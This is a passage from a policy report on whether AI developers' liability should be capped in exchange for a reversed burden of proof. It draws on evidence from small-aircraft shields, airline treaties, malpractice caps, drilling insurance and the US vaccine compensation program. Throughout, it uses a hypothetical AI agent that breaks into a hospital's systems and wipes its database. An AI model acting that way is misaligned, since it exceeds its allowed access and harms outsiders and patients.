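Doctors also injure their own patients, who can avoid a surgeon with a bad reputation. Trout, in his work on insurance, argues that market forces help discipline companies whose products hurt their customers, but do much less when the victims are outsiders. The hospital in the earlier example was an outsider, since it never chose the agent that wiped its database. Even if caps weaken care for customers only slightly, they could weaken care for third parties more.

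### A shield for makers of small aircraft

Until 1994, the makers of small American aircraft could be sued over any plane they had built, including some from the 1930s. That year, the General Aviation Revitalization Act barred most product liability claims over planes with fewer than 20 seats that were at least 18 years old. This immediately shielded manufacturers from most claims over about 65% of the fleet. At a typical manufacturer, lawsuits fell from a peak of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001.

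Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, compared planes older than 18 years with younger ones, before and after the act. They used accident and registration records from 1982 to 2003 for a sample of 20,000 aircraft. Once the act shielded its manufacturer from liability, a plane became about 11% less likely to have an accident in a given year. The figure was almost the same when they counted only planes that turned 18 after the act passed. Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) puts the reduction at 13.6% in the final version of the paper.

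When Helland and Tabarrok repeated their analysis as if the act had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared, as it should have. A narrower comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 suggested a decline of about 15%, but this was not statistically significant.

The apparent reason is that pilots and owners took over some of the work of preventing accidents, since a pilot who could no longer sue the maker had more to lose from a crash. Owners retired more of their old planes, and night flying fell by about two thirds, though Helland and Tabarrok had flying data for only two years after the act. They also examined accidents that the authorities blamed on weather alone, because the planes in those accidents should be fairly typical of the fleet. Among these planes, those whose makers could no longer be sued were 14.5% more likely to have had an inspection in the past year, and their crews wore seat belts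 and filed flight plans more often.

Helland and Tabarrok's study is probably the best evidence that a liability shield can make people safer. But it doesn't show whether a shield makes manufacturers careless, because the makers had designed these planes at least 18 years earlier and couldn't change them. Helland and Tabarrok chose the case for that reason, to measure only how pilots responded. A shield for frontier AI would cover models that developers have yet to train and test, and its effect on their training and testing decisions matters most.

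Helland and Tabarrok estimated that the act would have prevented about 150 accidents and 58 deaths in a year like 1993, assuming that deaths fell in the same proportion as accidents. But when they separated minor accidents from those that destroyed or substantially damaged the plane, only minor accidents declined. They put little weight on this breakdown because it relies on small numbers and implies that minor accidents almost vanished. If it is right, though, the shield saved few lives, and its effect on accidents gives little reassurance about catastrophes.

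### Could AI users or bystanders do the same?

A company that rents an AI agent could respond somewhat as the pilots did. If the billing firm could no longer sue the developer for its own losses, it might require a person to approve any login to another company's systems, or stop running the agent unattended overnight. Helland and Tabarrok doubt that consumers in other industries would respond as well, because aviation is heavily regulated and pilots have plenty of safety information. Pilots also risk dying in a crash. The billing firm knows far less about its agent than a pilot knows about a plane, and in the hospital accident it suffers none of the physical harm.

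The aircraft act did not require bystanders to take more care. AVweb's *GARA*, an article for pilots, explains that the shield does not apply to people injured on the ground, or if the maker knowingly misled the aviation regulator or hid information from it. A homeowner whose house is hit by an old plane, the nearest equivalent to the hospital, therefore kept the right to sue. A similar shield for AI developers would limit claims by the companies that use agents but preserve claims by third parties. SB 3444 in Illinois would do the opposite for the worst accidents.

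If lawmakers shielded developers from third-party claims, the hospital could repair its software and keep better backups. It would have only a modest extra reason to do so, because it probably bears most of its losses already. If it would win 15% of its lawsuits under the present rule, as in the earlier example, it expects to bear 85% of the cost of an accident, and a complete shield would raise this to 100%. The patients who receive the wrong doses can't take any precautions.

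The reversed burden of proof should make victims less careful, because people who expect compensation have less reason to protect themselves. Hospitals are unlikely to become careless with medication records as a result, but the effect could matter more for AI companies' business customers, who choose how much freedom to give an agent.

The aircraft study applies more directly to AI models whose weights were published years ago. Their developers cannot recall or repair the copies, much as Cessna could not redesign a plane from 1970. A shield against claims by people who still choose to run such a model would have little effect on the developer's current conduct, and it might encourage those people to switch to something safer. But the developer would anticipate the shield when deciding what to publish next, and AI developers publish new models far more often than aircraft makers introduce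 new designs.

### Whether protection helps an industry grow

The aircraft shield was meant to save a collapsing industry. Annual sales of small American aircraft had fallen from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. After the act passed, production rose substantially. Cessna and Beech, which had stopped making small aircraft because of liability, started again, and Piper re-entered the market in 1995 after a bankruptcy. Pilots' associations had lobbied for the act even though their members would lose the right to sue, because they feared nobody would build planes for them. Congress had shielded vaccine makers for a similar reason in 1986.

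In medicine, the evidence for this benefit is more mixed. Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that caps on noneconomic damages increase the supply of doctors in some circumstances. One study in their review found that the number of doctors increased in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits but not in those with a low risk, as one would expect if the caps were responsible. Other studies found no change.

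These benefits came where liability was driving producers away, so they are a weaker argument for capping liability in frontier AI, whose developers have expanded rapidly under ordinary negligence law. The argument could become stronger if courts or legislators made liability much stricter, for example by reversing the burden of proof. A cap could then keep useful products on the market, as Kaplow's theory suggests. Lawmakers would still need to decide whether they want more AI development.

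### Companies that cannot pay

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happens when a law raises the informal cap that bankruptcy puts on a small company's liability. In 2001, Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance for damages beyond their own assets. Insurers set premiums based on each driller's safety record and ability to cover environmental costs, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. Boomhower compared small drillers, which could most easily have escaped their debts through bankruptcy, with large ones.

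Small drillers' environmental record improved substantially, and they produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. Some high-cost drilling stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks its harm may have outweighed its benefits.

The Texas drilling result is good evidence for the judgment-proof theory and for insurance as a remedy. Its main limitation for AI is that some drillers may have become more careful while others shrank or left, and the result combines both effects. Both helped the environment in Texas, the second because larger companies were cleaner. Pushing small AI developers out of the market through compulsory insurance would improve safety only if the companies that replaced them were more careful. Insurers could also use drillers' safety records to help set prices, but no such records exist for the most serious AI accidents.

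The Texas law did not limit anyone's liability. Its results support the insurance half of a plan like Trout's, at least for developers too small to pay for the harm they might cause, but they don't support capping what a company as rich as Alphabet would owe.

### Studies of the burden of proof

The malpractice studies by Zabinski and Black, Currie and MacLeod, and Frakes and Jena isolate the effect of a cap. The aircraft study isolates the effect of a shield, but only on users. Medicine offers a stronger test of a shield, because active-duty American soldiers cannot sue military doctors who treat them on a base. Frakes and Gruber, whose work Courtemanche and Garuccio review, found that these doctors ordered fewer diagnostic procedures. The doctors also performed more Caesareans, with no detectable effect on the health of mothers or babies. Military doctors have superiors and professional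 duties to keep them careful, so these findings do not show how a company would behave without liability.

There is much less evidence on the burden of proof, and most of the legal changes researchers have studied made proof harder for victims. In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007), Rubin and Shepherd compared non-traffic accidental deaths across American states from 1981 to 2000. States that required stronger evidence for punitive damages had fewer deaths, as did states that capped noneconomic damages. Overall, they associated the reforms with about 24,000 fewer deaths. They suggest that lower liability costs made medicines, safety equipment and medical care cheaper, and that people may also have taken more care.

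This is the strongest statistical evidence against the idea that weaker liability means more harm. But the deaths came from many causes, most of them unrelated to the companies the reforms protected, so any effect had to come through prices or the behavior of millions of people. Another difference between the states could have produced the same pattern. A rule about punitive damages also affects only a small part of most lawsuits, while the bargain would change who must prove fault in every one.

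None of these studies tests a cap combined with a reversed burden of proof. The nearest real example is no-fault car insurance, which several American states and some other jurisdictions introduced from the 1970s onward. Injured people receive payment without proving that a driver was careless, and in return lose some or all of their right to sue. Nearly a dozen studies have not settled whether this increases traffic deaths. Engstrom reports that some researchers found a marked rise after New Zealand and Quebec completely abolished lawsuits over car accidents, while others, using data from American states and more sophisticated methods, found no effect.

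Even a clear answer would only partly apply to AI. Under no-fault insurance, a careless driver may never have to defend his conduct, but under the bargain a developer would have to prove in court that it took care or pay up to the cap. Careless drivers also risk their own lives, so they have a reason to be cautious whatever their insurance. Developers don't face that risk when, for example, their agent hacks into a hospital.

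## Airlines: the Warsaw and Montreal conventions

International airlines worked under the bargain for most of the twentieth century. The Warsaw Convention, which took effect in 1933, required airlines to prove after an accident that they had taken care, and limited what they owed each passenger. Governments raised the limit, airlines later waived it, and the Montreal Convention of 1999 dropped the cap on injury claims but kept the reversed burden of proof. This history is good evidence of how inflation erodes a cap and how victims' lawyers get around one, but much weaker evidence on whether a cap makes companies careless, because airlines had other strong reasons to avoid crashes.

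### The terms of 1929

Delegates from 33 countries met in Warsaw in 1929, two years after Charles Lindbergh flew the Atlantic. The only American airline with an international route at the time flew between Key West and Havana, according to *Block v. Compagnie Nationale Air France* (1967), a federal appeals court decision about a later crash. National laws on airline accidents conflicted. *The regime for international air carrier liability* (Grigorieff, 2021) explains that British law let an airline exclude all liability in its contract with the passenger, while French law did not.

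Four articles of the *Warsaw Convention* (1929) set out the bargain. Article 17 makes the airline liable if a passenger dies or is injured in an accident on board, or while boarding or leaving the plane. Article 20 lets the airline avoid liability if it proves that it and its agents took "all necessary measures" to avoid the damage, or that they could not have taken them. The airline is therefore presumed to be at fault. The passenger's family doesn't have to find out why the plane crashed, and the airline is liable if the cause remains unknown.

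Article 22 limits the airline's liability to 125,000 gold francs per passenger. Each franc stood for a fixed weight of gold, making the cap worth about 7.4 kilograms of gold. That was about $4,900 in 1929 (roughly $95,000 in today's money) and $8,300 (roughly $205,000) after the United States devalued the dollar against gold in 1934, the year it joined the treaty. The airline and passenger can agree on a higher limit by "special contract", but Article 23 voids any lower one.

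Under Article 25, an airline lost the protection of the limit if it caused the damage by "wilful misconduct", or by a fault that the local court treated as equivalent. *A 73-Year Odyssey* (2002) notes that the passenger had to prove this. The burden of proof therefore moved back to the victim for the largest claims.

The treaty's benefit to passengers depended on the law it replaced. Someone flying with a British airline whose ticket excluded all liability went from having no claim to having one worth up to 125,000 francs. A passenger who could already sue for full damages gained an easier case but could win much less. Similarly, a cap with presumed fault would help a business customer that had signed away its right to sue an AI developer, if the law voided that clause as Article 23 did. The hospital in the earlier example has signed nothing away, so its only gain would be the easier proof.

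### The arguments for the cap

In a 1934 statement to the Senate, quoted by the Fifth Circuit, the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, gave his reasons for both the liability cap and the reversed burden of proof. He expected the cap to reduce litigation and make insurance easier to price, which would lower airlines' costs and eventually fares. He thought it reasonable to put the burden of proof on the airline because passengers have difficulty establishing the cause of an accident. He did not argue that the treaty would make flying safer.

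Andreas Lowenfeld and Allan Mendelsohn, two State Department lawyers who later helped renegotiate the American position, published the leading account of the Warsaw Convention in 1967. *Mismanagement and Misinterpretation* (Bechky 1994) reports that they considered limiting liability clearly more important to the drafters than shifting the burden of proof, although they also called the exchange of a liability cap for a shifted burden the treaty's "essential bargain".

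The fullest examination of the case for caps is *Limitation of Liabilities in International Air Law*, a 1954 book by the Dutch lawyer Huib Drion. Pratt (1962), in *Contractual Limitation of Servants' Liability in Air Carriage*, reports that Drion considered eight arguments and found substance in only three. For death and injury, he accepted that passengers are better placed than the airline to insure the part of their loss that exceeds the average, and that a fixed sum reduces litigation by making settlement easy. He accepted the third argument, that the cap is a fair exchange for the heavier liability the treaty imposes, only for goods.

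The most careful early defense of airline caps did not justify them, at least for passengers, as an exchange for a reversed burden of proof. Nor did it justify them as protection for a young industry, the reason later writers usually give.

Drion's insurance argument makes sense for a highly paid lawyer, who knows his family would lose more than most if he died and can buy a policy before he flies. The argument assumes passengers know about the cap. The treaty required a statement on the ticket for this reason, but Sipos (2019), in *The Modernisation of Air Carrier Liability*, observes that most passengers never read the conditions. For AI, the argument would fit a company that rents an agent and can read the contract. It fits the hospital less well, since hospitals can insure against computer failures but cannot know which developers' agents might break in, and the hospital's patients are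 in an even worse position.

### What the airline stood to pay

The Warsaw Convention's cap was so low that a reversed burden of proof could hardly have made up for it. In June 1962, an Air France jet crashed on takeoff at Orly, killing all 122 passengers. The Fifth Circuit held that the convention applied and that each family could recover at most $8,291.87, worth about $90,000 today. At that limit, the total for all 122 passengers was just over $1 million, while a new jet of that type cost several times as much.

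If each death had caused $100,000 of loss, the limit that the American government asked other countries to accept in 1965, the airline would have paid about 8% of the loss under the treaty even if families always won. Without the treaty, it would have expected to pay more than that if families won more than about 8% of their suits. A reversed burden can therefore offset a cap this low only where victims would almost never win without the reversal. The theory section reached the same conclusion for very large accidents, and here it holds for the death of a single passenger.

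The cap applied per passenger, not per accident, so an airline's liability still grew with the number of deaths. This preserved some incentive to prevent the worst crashes, though the treaty made it small.

### Seventy years of revisions

The table gives the main changes for passengers' death and injury claims. The sums in today's money are rough conversions using American consumer prices.

| Year | Instrument | What the airline could argue | Limit per passenger | In today's money |
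|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | Warsaw Convention | That it took all necessary measures | 125,000 francs ($8,300 from 1934) | $205,000 |
| 1955 | Hague Protocol | The same | 250,000 francs ($16,600) | $205,000 |
| 1966 | Montreal Agreement, for flights serving the United States | Only that the passenger was at fault | $75,000 | $770,000 |
| 1995 | Airlines' own agreement | Treaty defenses, unless the airline waived them | None | None |
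| 1999 | Montreal Convention | Nothing about its own care for the first 100,000 SDR; lack of negligence above that | None | Strict tier worth $270,000 |

(An SDR, or Special Drawing Right, is a unit that the International Monetary Fund bases on several major currencies.)

The Hague Protocol doubled the limit because inflation had made it too small. American prices had doubled since 1934, so for Americans the change only restored the original value. The protocol also rewrote the test for exceeding the limit, which courts in English-speaking countries had found confusing. Victims now had to show that the airline intended the damage, or acted recklessly and knew that damage would probably result.

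The United States signed the protocol in 1956, but the Senate did not approve it. American lawyers for accident victims thought the limit was far too low, and the shifted burden of proof that came in return helped their clients less and less. In air crash cases, courts had grown more willing to apply *res ipsa loquitur*, the doctrine that lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident alone. Lowenfeld and Mendelsohn therefore concluded that the treaty's shifted burden gave passengers no substantial benefit they would otherwise lack.

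The same problem could arise in a bargain for AI. The developer's cap would be fixed by statute, but the value of a reversed burden of proof to victims depends on how much it improves on ordinary law, which can become more favorable to them. If American courts adopted Ramakrishnan's rule that a clear malfunction gets the victim to a jury, victims would have much of the benefit of a presumption of fault without the bargain, but their damages would still be capped.

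On November 15, 1965, the United States gave the required six months' notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention. It had asked for a liability limit of $100,000, or $75,000 while talks continued, which many governments considered excessive. Bechky describes a last-minute compromise in which every airline operating in the United States signed a contract raising its limit to $75,000, and Washington withdrew its notice two days before the deadline. No government was a party to the contract. The airlines relied on Article 22 of the convention, which let them agree to a higher limit.

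The airlines also gave up the right to escape liability by proving their care. On flights that began, ended or made a planned stop in the United States, the presumption of fault became strict liability up to the cap. A careless airline probably still paid less than it would have if American passengers had recovered their full damages under ordinary law. The new cap harmed safety incentives less than the old one had, but this gain soon shrank. The parties had called the new cap interim, yet it remained in place for about thirty years, and by 1992 inflation had removed more than three quarters of its value.

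Governments tried to replace it. The Guatemala City Protocol of 1971 would have introduced limits that applied even in cases of misconduct, but it never took effect, and probably couldn't have without American ratification. A set of protocols from 1975 would have raised the limit to 100,000 SDR. The US Senate voted 50 to 42 for them in 1983, short of the two-thirds majority a treaty needs.

Individual countries and airlines then acted alone. In 1988, Italy raised the limit for its own airlines and for foreign ones stopping there. Ten Japanese airlines gave up the limits entirely in November 1992, again using Article 22, according to Grigorieff. In October 1995, a large group of airlines agreed in Kuala Lumpur to do the same, and by 2020, 116 had signed the agreement that put this into practice. The European Community removed the limit for its airlines in 1997. Under its regulation, they also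 could not defend themselves against the first 100,000 SDR of a claim by arguing that they had been careful. After a death, they had to pay the family at least 15,000 SDR within fifteen days of identifying who was entitled to compensation.

Airlines waived the cap partly because the industry had matured and could buy insurance for much larger awards, as critics of the cap had pointed out for decades. Keeping the cap would also have meant a growing patchwork of national limits, which defeated the treaty's purpose of making the rules uniform. AI developers might find comparable insurance harder to buy, because insurers lack the long records they had for air crashes.

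### The rule that replaced the cap

The 1999 Montreal Convention, in force since 2003, turned this arrangement into a treaty. An airline is strictly liable for the first part of a passenger's damages. Above that, it can avoid liability by showing that it was not negligent, as the law firm Deneys explains in a note on the current limits. The passenger never has to prove fault. Claims for death and injury have no financial limit, according to the ticket notice prescribed by IATA (2024), the airlines' trade association.

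If a passenger suffers $2 million of harm on a flight today, the airline owes roughly the first $200,000 regardless of fault, and the other $1.8 million unless it can prove it was not negligent. In 1962, the airline's liability would have been capped at $8,300, and on a flight to New York in 1970, it would have been capped at $75,000. In both cases, the claimant could recover more only by proving wilful misconduct.

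The present rule is close to the combination the theory section favored, in which a careless company pays the whole loss and a careful one can avoid most of the liability by proving its care. Under the strict tier, small claims also require no argument about the airline's conduct. Hull's two aims for victims, quicker payment and easier proof, turned out to be achievable without a cap on serious claims. This weakens the case that an AI bargain must include a cap, although the airlines accepted uncapped liability only after more than sixty years under caps.

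The 1999 treaty also made the liability limit easier to raise, fixing the flaw that had undermined the Warsaw treaty. Raising the old limit had required each government to ratify a new protocol, and 22 countries that had joined the Warsaw treaty had still not ratified the Hague Protocol in 2021. Now the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, reviews the strict-liability tier for inflation every five years, and a new figure takes effect unless a majority of member countries objects. The tier rose from 100,000 SDR to 113,100 in 2009 and 128,821 in 2019, according to ICAO's *2019 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention of 1999* (2019). On December 28, 2024, it rose to 151,880 SDR, about $202,500 at the exchange rate in ICAO's *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024).

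Any cap for AI developers would need similar indexing. Even an indexed cap could fall behind, because consumer prices don't measure how much damage a more capable model could do. The 1929 delegates knew roughly how many people a plane could carry, but the drafters of an AI cap would lack a comparable guide to the scale of possible harm.

### Suits to break the cap

Hull expected the cap to reduce litigation. In the largest disasters, it moved the litigation to the cap breaker.

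On December 21, 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie. The families of 210 passengers could have collected $75,000 per passenger, or about $16 million in total, with almost no argument. To recover their full damages, they had to prove that Pan Am's security failures were wilful misconduct. One press estimate put those damages at $300 million, about 19 times the capped total, and another put them at £500 million. The families would keep the capped sum even if they failed to prove misconduct, so they risked only time and legal costs. A federal jury found wilful misconduct in July 1992. The first three damage awards were $9.23 million, $9 million and $1.74 million. In September 1994, an appeals court upheld the verdict on liability but ordered the trial court to recalculate those awards. The families of 207 other passengers were still waiting for their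 trials.

A Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in September 1983, after the plane strayed into Soviet airspace. The families won a finding of wilful misconduct without the flight recorder, which the Soviet Union had secretly kept. Boris Yeltsin released it in 1992, and the airline then asked the court to throw out the judgment. The judge refused, partly because he thought the new evidence unlikely to change the verdict. The case was in its eleventh year when Bechky wrote.

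He still thinks the treaty's formula is well designed to promote settlement, and blames much of the delay on how American judges managed the cases and interpreted the treaty. He may be partly right, but the gap between capped and full damages seems large enough to explain why families went to trial. A cap of $25 million on the accident at ten hospitals described earlier would leave $675 million unpaid. The victims' lawyers would have a strong reason to spend years trying to prove gross negligence, while the developer held the evidence.

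Bechky thinks these long trials of Pan Am should have encouraged other airlines to enforce their security measures. He also notes that the families used the attention to campaign successfully for security legislation and an anti-terrorism treaty. He doesn't measure any effect on security, but his argument is plausible. It suggests a drawback to quick settlement, since the public may never learn what a developer's tests showed if the developer pays the capped sum at once.

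Some other attempts to escape the limit relied on the size of the print on the ticket, as Sipos describes, which had nothing to do with how carefully the airline flew. In *Lisi v. Alitalia* (1966), an American appeals court removed the limit because the airline had printed the warning in 4-point type, too small for passengers to read. In *Chan v. Korean Air Lines* (1989), which arose from Flight 007, the Supreme Court let the airline keep its limit although it had used 8-point type and the 1966 agreement required 10-point.

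The Supreme Court of Canada treated two passengers' families differently after a 1966 crash in Tokyo. Because of the passengers' routes, one ticket fell under the original Warsaw Convention and the other under the Hague Protocol, which had a stricter rule on notices of the liability cap. The family under the protocol escaped the cap because the notice was in small print.

Rulings like these gave airlines a reason to print better tickets. They added some expected liability, since an airline could not be sure that its cap would hold, but they did not reward safer flying. *Carriage by Air in the U.S. Court of Appeals*, in *Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly*, described American courts as "largely willing" to find ways around the limits. A cap that judges consider unjust may therefore protect a company less, and less predictably, than its text suggests, which would also make it less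 useful to insurers.

### Suing someone else

Families could also look for a defendant whose liability was not capped. McGilchrist, in *Air Traffic Control*, predicted that publicity over the crash of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris in the 1970s would lead victims to look beyond the airline. The plane's maker was an obvious defendant, because a cargo door with a flawed design had come open in flight and the treaty did not limit a manufacturer's liability. The uncapped claims in that case fell on a company that could have prevented the crash.

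The U.S. Department of Justice (1987) told the Supreme Court that crash victims sometimes sued the federal government along with the airline, and that the liability limit protected only the airline. The more a cap reduces what the airline owes, the more a victim gains by showing that an air traffic controller or a parts supplier was partly at fault. The effect on safety depends on whether the new defendant could have done much to prevent the accident.

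A family might avoid the airline's liability limit by suing an employee, such as the pilot, for the full amount. Pratt explains that pilots' representatives and some governments pressed airlines to cover such claims, and that many airlines felt morally bound to do so. Airlines that did so ended up paying the uncapped damages. The Hague Protocol closed this gap by extending the limit to employees acting within the scope of their jobs.

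The victims of an AI agent would have similar choices. If a developer's liability had a cap and the billing firm's did not, the hospital would sue the billing firm, which might be unable to pay and could have done little about the flaw in the model's training. Trout's plan would prevent this by allowing suits only against the developer, but it would also remove the option of suing a defendant without a cap, which made low airline caps tolerable for some families.

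### Accident rates

Flying became much safer while the caps were in force. Grigorieff gives a rate of 28 fatal accidents per 100 million passenger-kilometers for 1925 to 1929 and 0.02 for 1999, a 1,400-fold improvement. A liability cap therefore does not necessarily make an industry dangerous, but safety might have improved faster without one.

Several forces that did not depend on what a family could recover in court were also pushing airlines toward safety. Governments licensed pilots and aircraft, and could ground either. Official investigators looked for the cause of each serious crash and published their findings, so airlines could learn from each other's accidents. Engines, radar and navigation also improved.

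A crash also cost the airline far more than its capped damages, because it lost the plane and customers. Pan Am sued Libya for $300 million over the Lockerbie bombing, for the destroyed Boeing 747 and lost business. The airline may have inflated the claim, but it was about 19 times the $16 million it would have owed the passengers' families under the cap. A former head of the company called the disaster the "fatal blow" to Pan Am, which collapsed in 1991. Sixteen crew members also died on the flight, and the risk to their own lives gives pilots a direct reason to fly carefully.

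An AI developer faces weaker versions of these pressures. If its agent wipes a hospital's database, the model is undamaged and the developer can keep selling it. Customers might leave, but the agent may have served them well, since the victim was someone else. Most places have no licensing body that could have blocked the model's release, and nobody has to investigate the accident and publish its cause. For these reasons, a cap that did little harm in aviation could do more harm in AI.

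The cap also applied only to passengers whose tickets were for international journeys. Bechky cites a flight to San Francisco that crashed on takeoff from Kennedy Airport in New York. Three of the passengers held tickets for journeys abroad, so the treaty governed their claims. State law, without the treaty's limit, governed the claims of passengers with domestic tickets. An American airline deciding how much to spend on maintenance therefore had to consider full damages for many of its passengers, and the same mechanics, pilots and planes often served both groups.

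This makes the effect of the cap hard to isolate. The 1966 agreement raised the limit ninefold for flights serving the United States and left it alone elsewhere. But an airline that took more care because of its New York route would probably take more care on its other routes too, so a comparison between routes would understate the effect. The Japanese waiver of 1992 avoids that problem because it changed liability across whole airlines. With only ten airlines and very few fatal crashes, however, a large change in risk could easily go unnoticed for decades.

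### Passengers and people on the ground

The Lockerbie bombing also killed eleven people in the town. The Warsaw Convention covers only passengers and cargo, so the claims of the town victims' families fell under American state law. At least 549 residents sued Pan Am. The convention limited what the airline owed passengers' families unless they proved wilful misconduct, but it set no limit on claims from people on the ground.

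The Fifth Circuit explained that the treaty relies on a contract because both sides then know the rules in advance, and a passenger can work out how much insurance to buy. The residents of Lockerbie, by contrast, had no ticket with a warning on it and got no cheaper fare in return for the risk. They would have received only part of the benefits Hull promised passengers, which were lower fares and easier proof. Congress drew a similar line between passengers and people on the ground in 1994, when it shielded makers of small aircraft but left people on the ground free to sue.

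Governments tried to extend the bargain to people on the ground through the Rome Convention of 1952, which made the operator of a foreign aircraft liable for surface damage without proof of fault and set caps that rose with the aircraft's weight. The United States took part in the negotiations but neither signed nor ratified the treaty. Only about fifty countries joined, compared with 152 for the Warsaw Convention.

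The Rome Convention's terms were not obviously worse for victims than Warsaw's, since ground victims did not have to prove fault and airlines could not avoid liability by proving they had taken care. The likelier obstacle to ratification is that a government had little to gain. By joining, it would limit what foreign airlines owed its own residents, who had never agreed to the risk and might already recover full damages under national law. A legislature considering a cap on what AI developers owe outsiders would face the same objection, and the cap would be harder to justify if the developers were domestic companies that it could regulate directly.

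## Vaccines: the US injury compensation program

In 1986, Congress gave the makers of childhood vaccines more protection from lawsuits than airlines had. Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, a family that blames a vaccine for an injury must first file a claim with a federal compensation program, where it doesn't have to prove that anyone was at fault. The program's fund comes from a tax on every dose. The tax is the same however many people a company's vaccine injures, so the program removes most of the safety incentive that lawsuits provide. Its record is some of the best evidence on how a tightly regulated industry behaves when that incentive is weak.

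### The whooping cough lawsuits

Whooping cough, or pertussis, is a bacterial infection that can kill infants. Until the 1990s, most American children received a pertussis vaccine made from whole killed bacteria, in a combined shot called DTP that also contained diphtheria and tetanus vaccines. The shot often caused fever and occasionally convulsions, and many parents came to believe that it also caused permanent brain damage.

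Lawsuits against three DTP makers rose from 4 in 1980 to 73 in 1984, and the average sum demanded from $10.8 million to $46.5 million (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023, *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?*). Many companies left the market. By 1986, only two still made DTP, and the polio vaccine and the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) had one maker each.

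In a 1994 study, the economist Richard Manning measured what the lawsuits cost buyers by comparing the prices of DTP and DT, a nearly identical shot without the pertussis part. In 1975, a dose of DTP cost 76 cents and a dose of DT 74 cents, but the prices moved far apart after 1982. *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2010) extends Manning's work and reports that liability costs made up nearly 96% of DTP's price by 1986.

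Costs like these give a company a strong reason to develop a safer vaccine only if courts can tell which injuries the vaccine caused, and later research suggests that this was very hard. In 2006, the neurologist Samuel Berkovic and colleagues tested 14 patients whose brain damage had begun soon after a pertussis vaccination, and found that 11 had a genetic mutation linked to severe epilepsy. A company can't prevent injuries that its vaccine doesn't cause, so making it pay for them doesn't reward it for making the vaccine safer.

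*Vaccines and Product Liability* (1985), an article in the magazine *Regulation* from the height of the crisis, argues more broadly that judges are bad product designers because they see the injured child in court and have trouble giving weight to the benefits other people would lose if the product changed.

### One family's petition

Hannah Bruesewitz, an infant in Pennsylvania, began having seizures within 24 hours of a DTP shot in April 1992. She had more than 100 in the next month, and doctors diagnosed a lasting seizure disorder and developmental delay. Her parents' claim, described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), went through nearly every stage of the system.

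The U.S. Code's *Petitions for compensation* requires families to go through the program before suing a manufacturer for more than $1,000, so her parents filed a petition with the Court of Federal Claims in Washington in April 1995. The opposing party in these cases is the secretary of health and human services, so the manufacturer takes no part. A special master, an official who hears only vaccine cases, decides without a jury.

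The family does not have to show that the vaccine was defective or its maker careless, but it may have to prove that the vaccine caused the injury. The Vaccine Injury Table lists injuries for each vaccine, with a period in which the first symptoms must appear. If a child's injury matches the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it, and the government must prove that something else did. If it doesn't match, the family must prove that the vaccine was more likely than not the cause. In *Althen* (2005), a federal appeals court made this easier by letting families win without published studies if they have a sound medical theory, a logical chain of cause and effect, and plausible timing.

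When Hannah received her shot, the table listed seizure disorders like hers. The health department deleted that entry a month before her parents filed, so they lost the presumption. In December 2002, more than seven years after the petition, a special master rejected the claim. The program still paid $126,800 for the family's legal fees and costs, because it pays lawyers for reasonable claims that fail.

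If they had won, the fund would have paid for Hannah's care and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. For a death, it pays $250,000. The total award has no cap, according to HRSA (2025), the health agency that runs the program. A child who needs nursing for life can therefore receive millions of dollars, far more than the family of a child who dies.

### The right to sue afterward

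A family that dislikes the result can reject it and sue the manufacturer in an ordinary court. Hannah's parents did this in 2005, arguing that the maker, Lederle, which had become part of Wyeth, could have sold a vaccine with a safer design.

The Act protects a maker from liability for side effects that were "unavoidable" even though it made the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. The parents argued that a side effect is avoidable if a safer design was possible, so a court has to check whether one was. In 2011, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this reading by six votes to two. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that the Act mentions two of the usual grounds for product liability suits, faulty manufacture and faulty warnings, but not the third, faulty design, so Congress must have meant to bar every design claim. He described the makers' protection as given in exchange for the compensation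 program, which is the kind of bargain this report examines.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that nobody would then make sure companies improved their designs as science advanced. Scalia replied that Congress had left that job to federal agencies, which license vaccines, monitor their side effects and fund research into better ones.

Families can still sue over a contaminated batch or a missing warning, though the law presumes that a warning is adequate if it meets federal requirements. They can seek punitive damages only for serious misconduct, such as fraud or hiding safety information from regulators. A company that handles its batches and paperwork properly therefore faces almost no risk of liability for a vaccine that causes more side effects than necessary.

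### A tax that ignores the maker's record

An extra injury costs a vaccine maker nothing under the program, whereas every death added to an airline's liability under the Warsaw Convention. The tax is 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so an MMR shot carries a tax of $2.25. In the program's first years, Congress set a separate rate for each vaccine to reflect its expected liability costs, including $4.56 for DTP and 6 cents for DT, but competing makers of the same vaccine still paid the same rate.

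Suppose a company could spend $10 million a year on a purer vaccine that would prevent 50 injuries a year. The fund's average award since 1988 is about $378,000, so the fund would save about $19 million a year. The company would save nothing, because it would sell the same number of doses and pay the same tax.

Victims also get a presumption of causation, whereas the airline treaty gave them a presumption of fault. Since nobody examines the company's conduct, the program treats careful and careless makers the same. If lawmakers set up a similar fund for harm from AI, the hospital in the earlier example might receive money quickly, but the developer would pay the same amount whether or not it had tested its agent.

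Any pressure on vaccine makers to be careful must therefore come from elsewhere, mainly the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must license a vaccine before anyone can sell it. Philipson and colleagues explain that the effect of a liability shield depends on the minimum level of safety the FDA sets. If that minimum is higher than the level a company would choose under the threat of lawsuits, a shield lowers prices without reducing safety, because the company has to meet the minimum either way. If the minimum is lower, a shield reduces both safety and prices.

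They think the FDA's minimum is usually the higher of the two, partly because a 1993 RAND study found that companies seldom run more trials than the agency demands. The study is reasonable evidence for vaccines, but American law requires no similar license before a company releases an AI model, so under the same theory a shield for AI developers would reduce safety.

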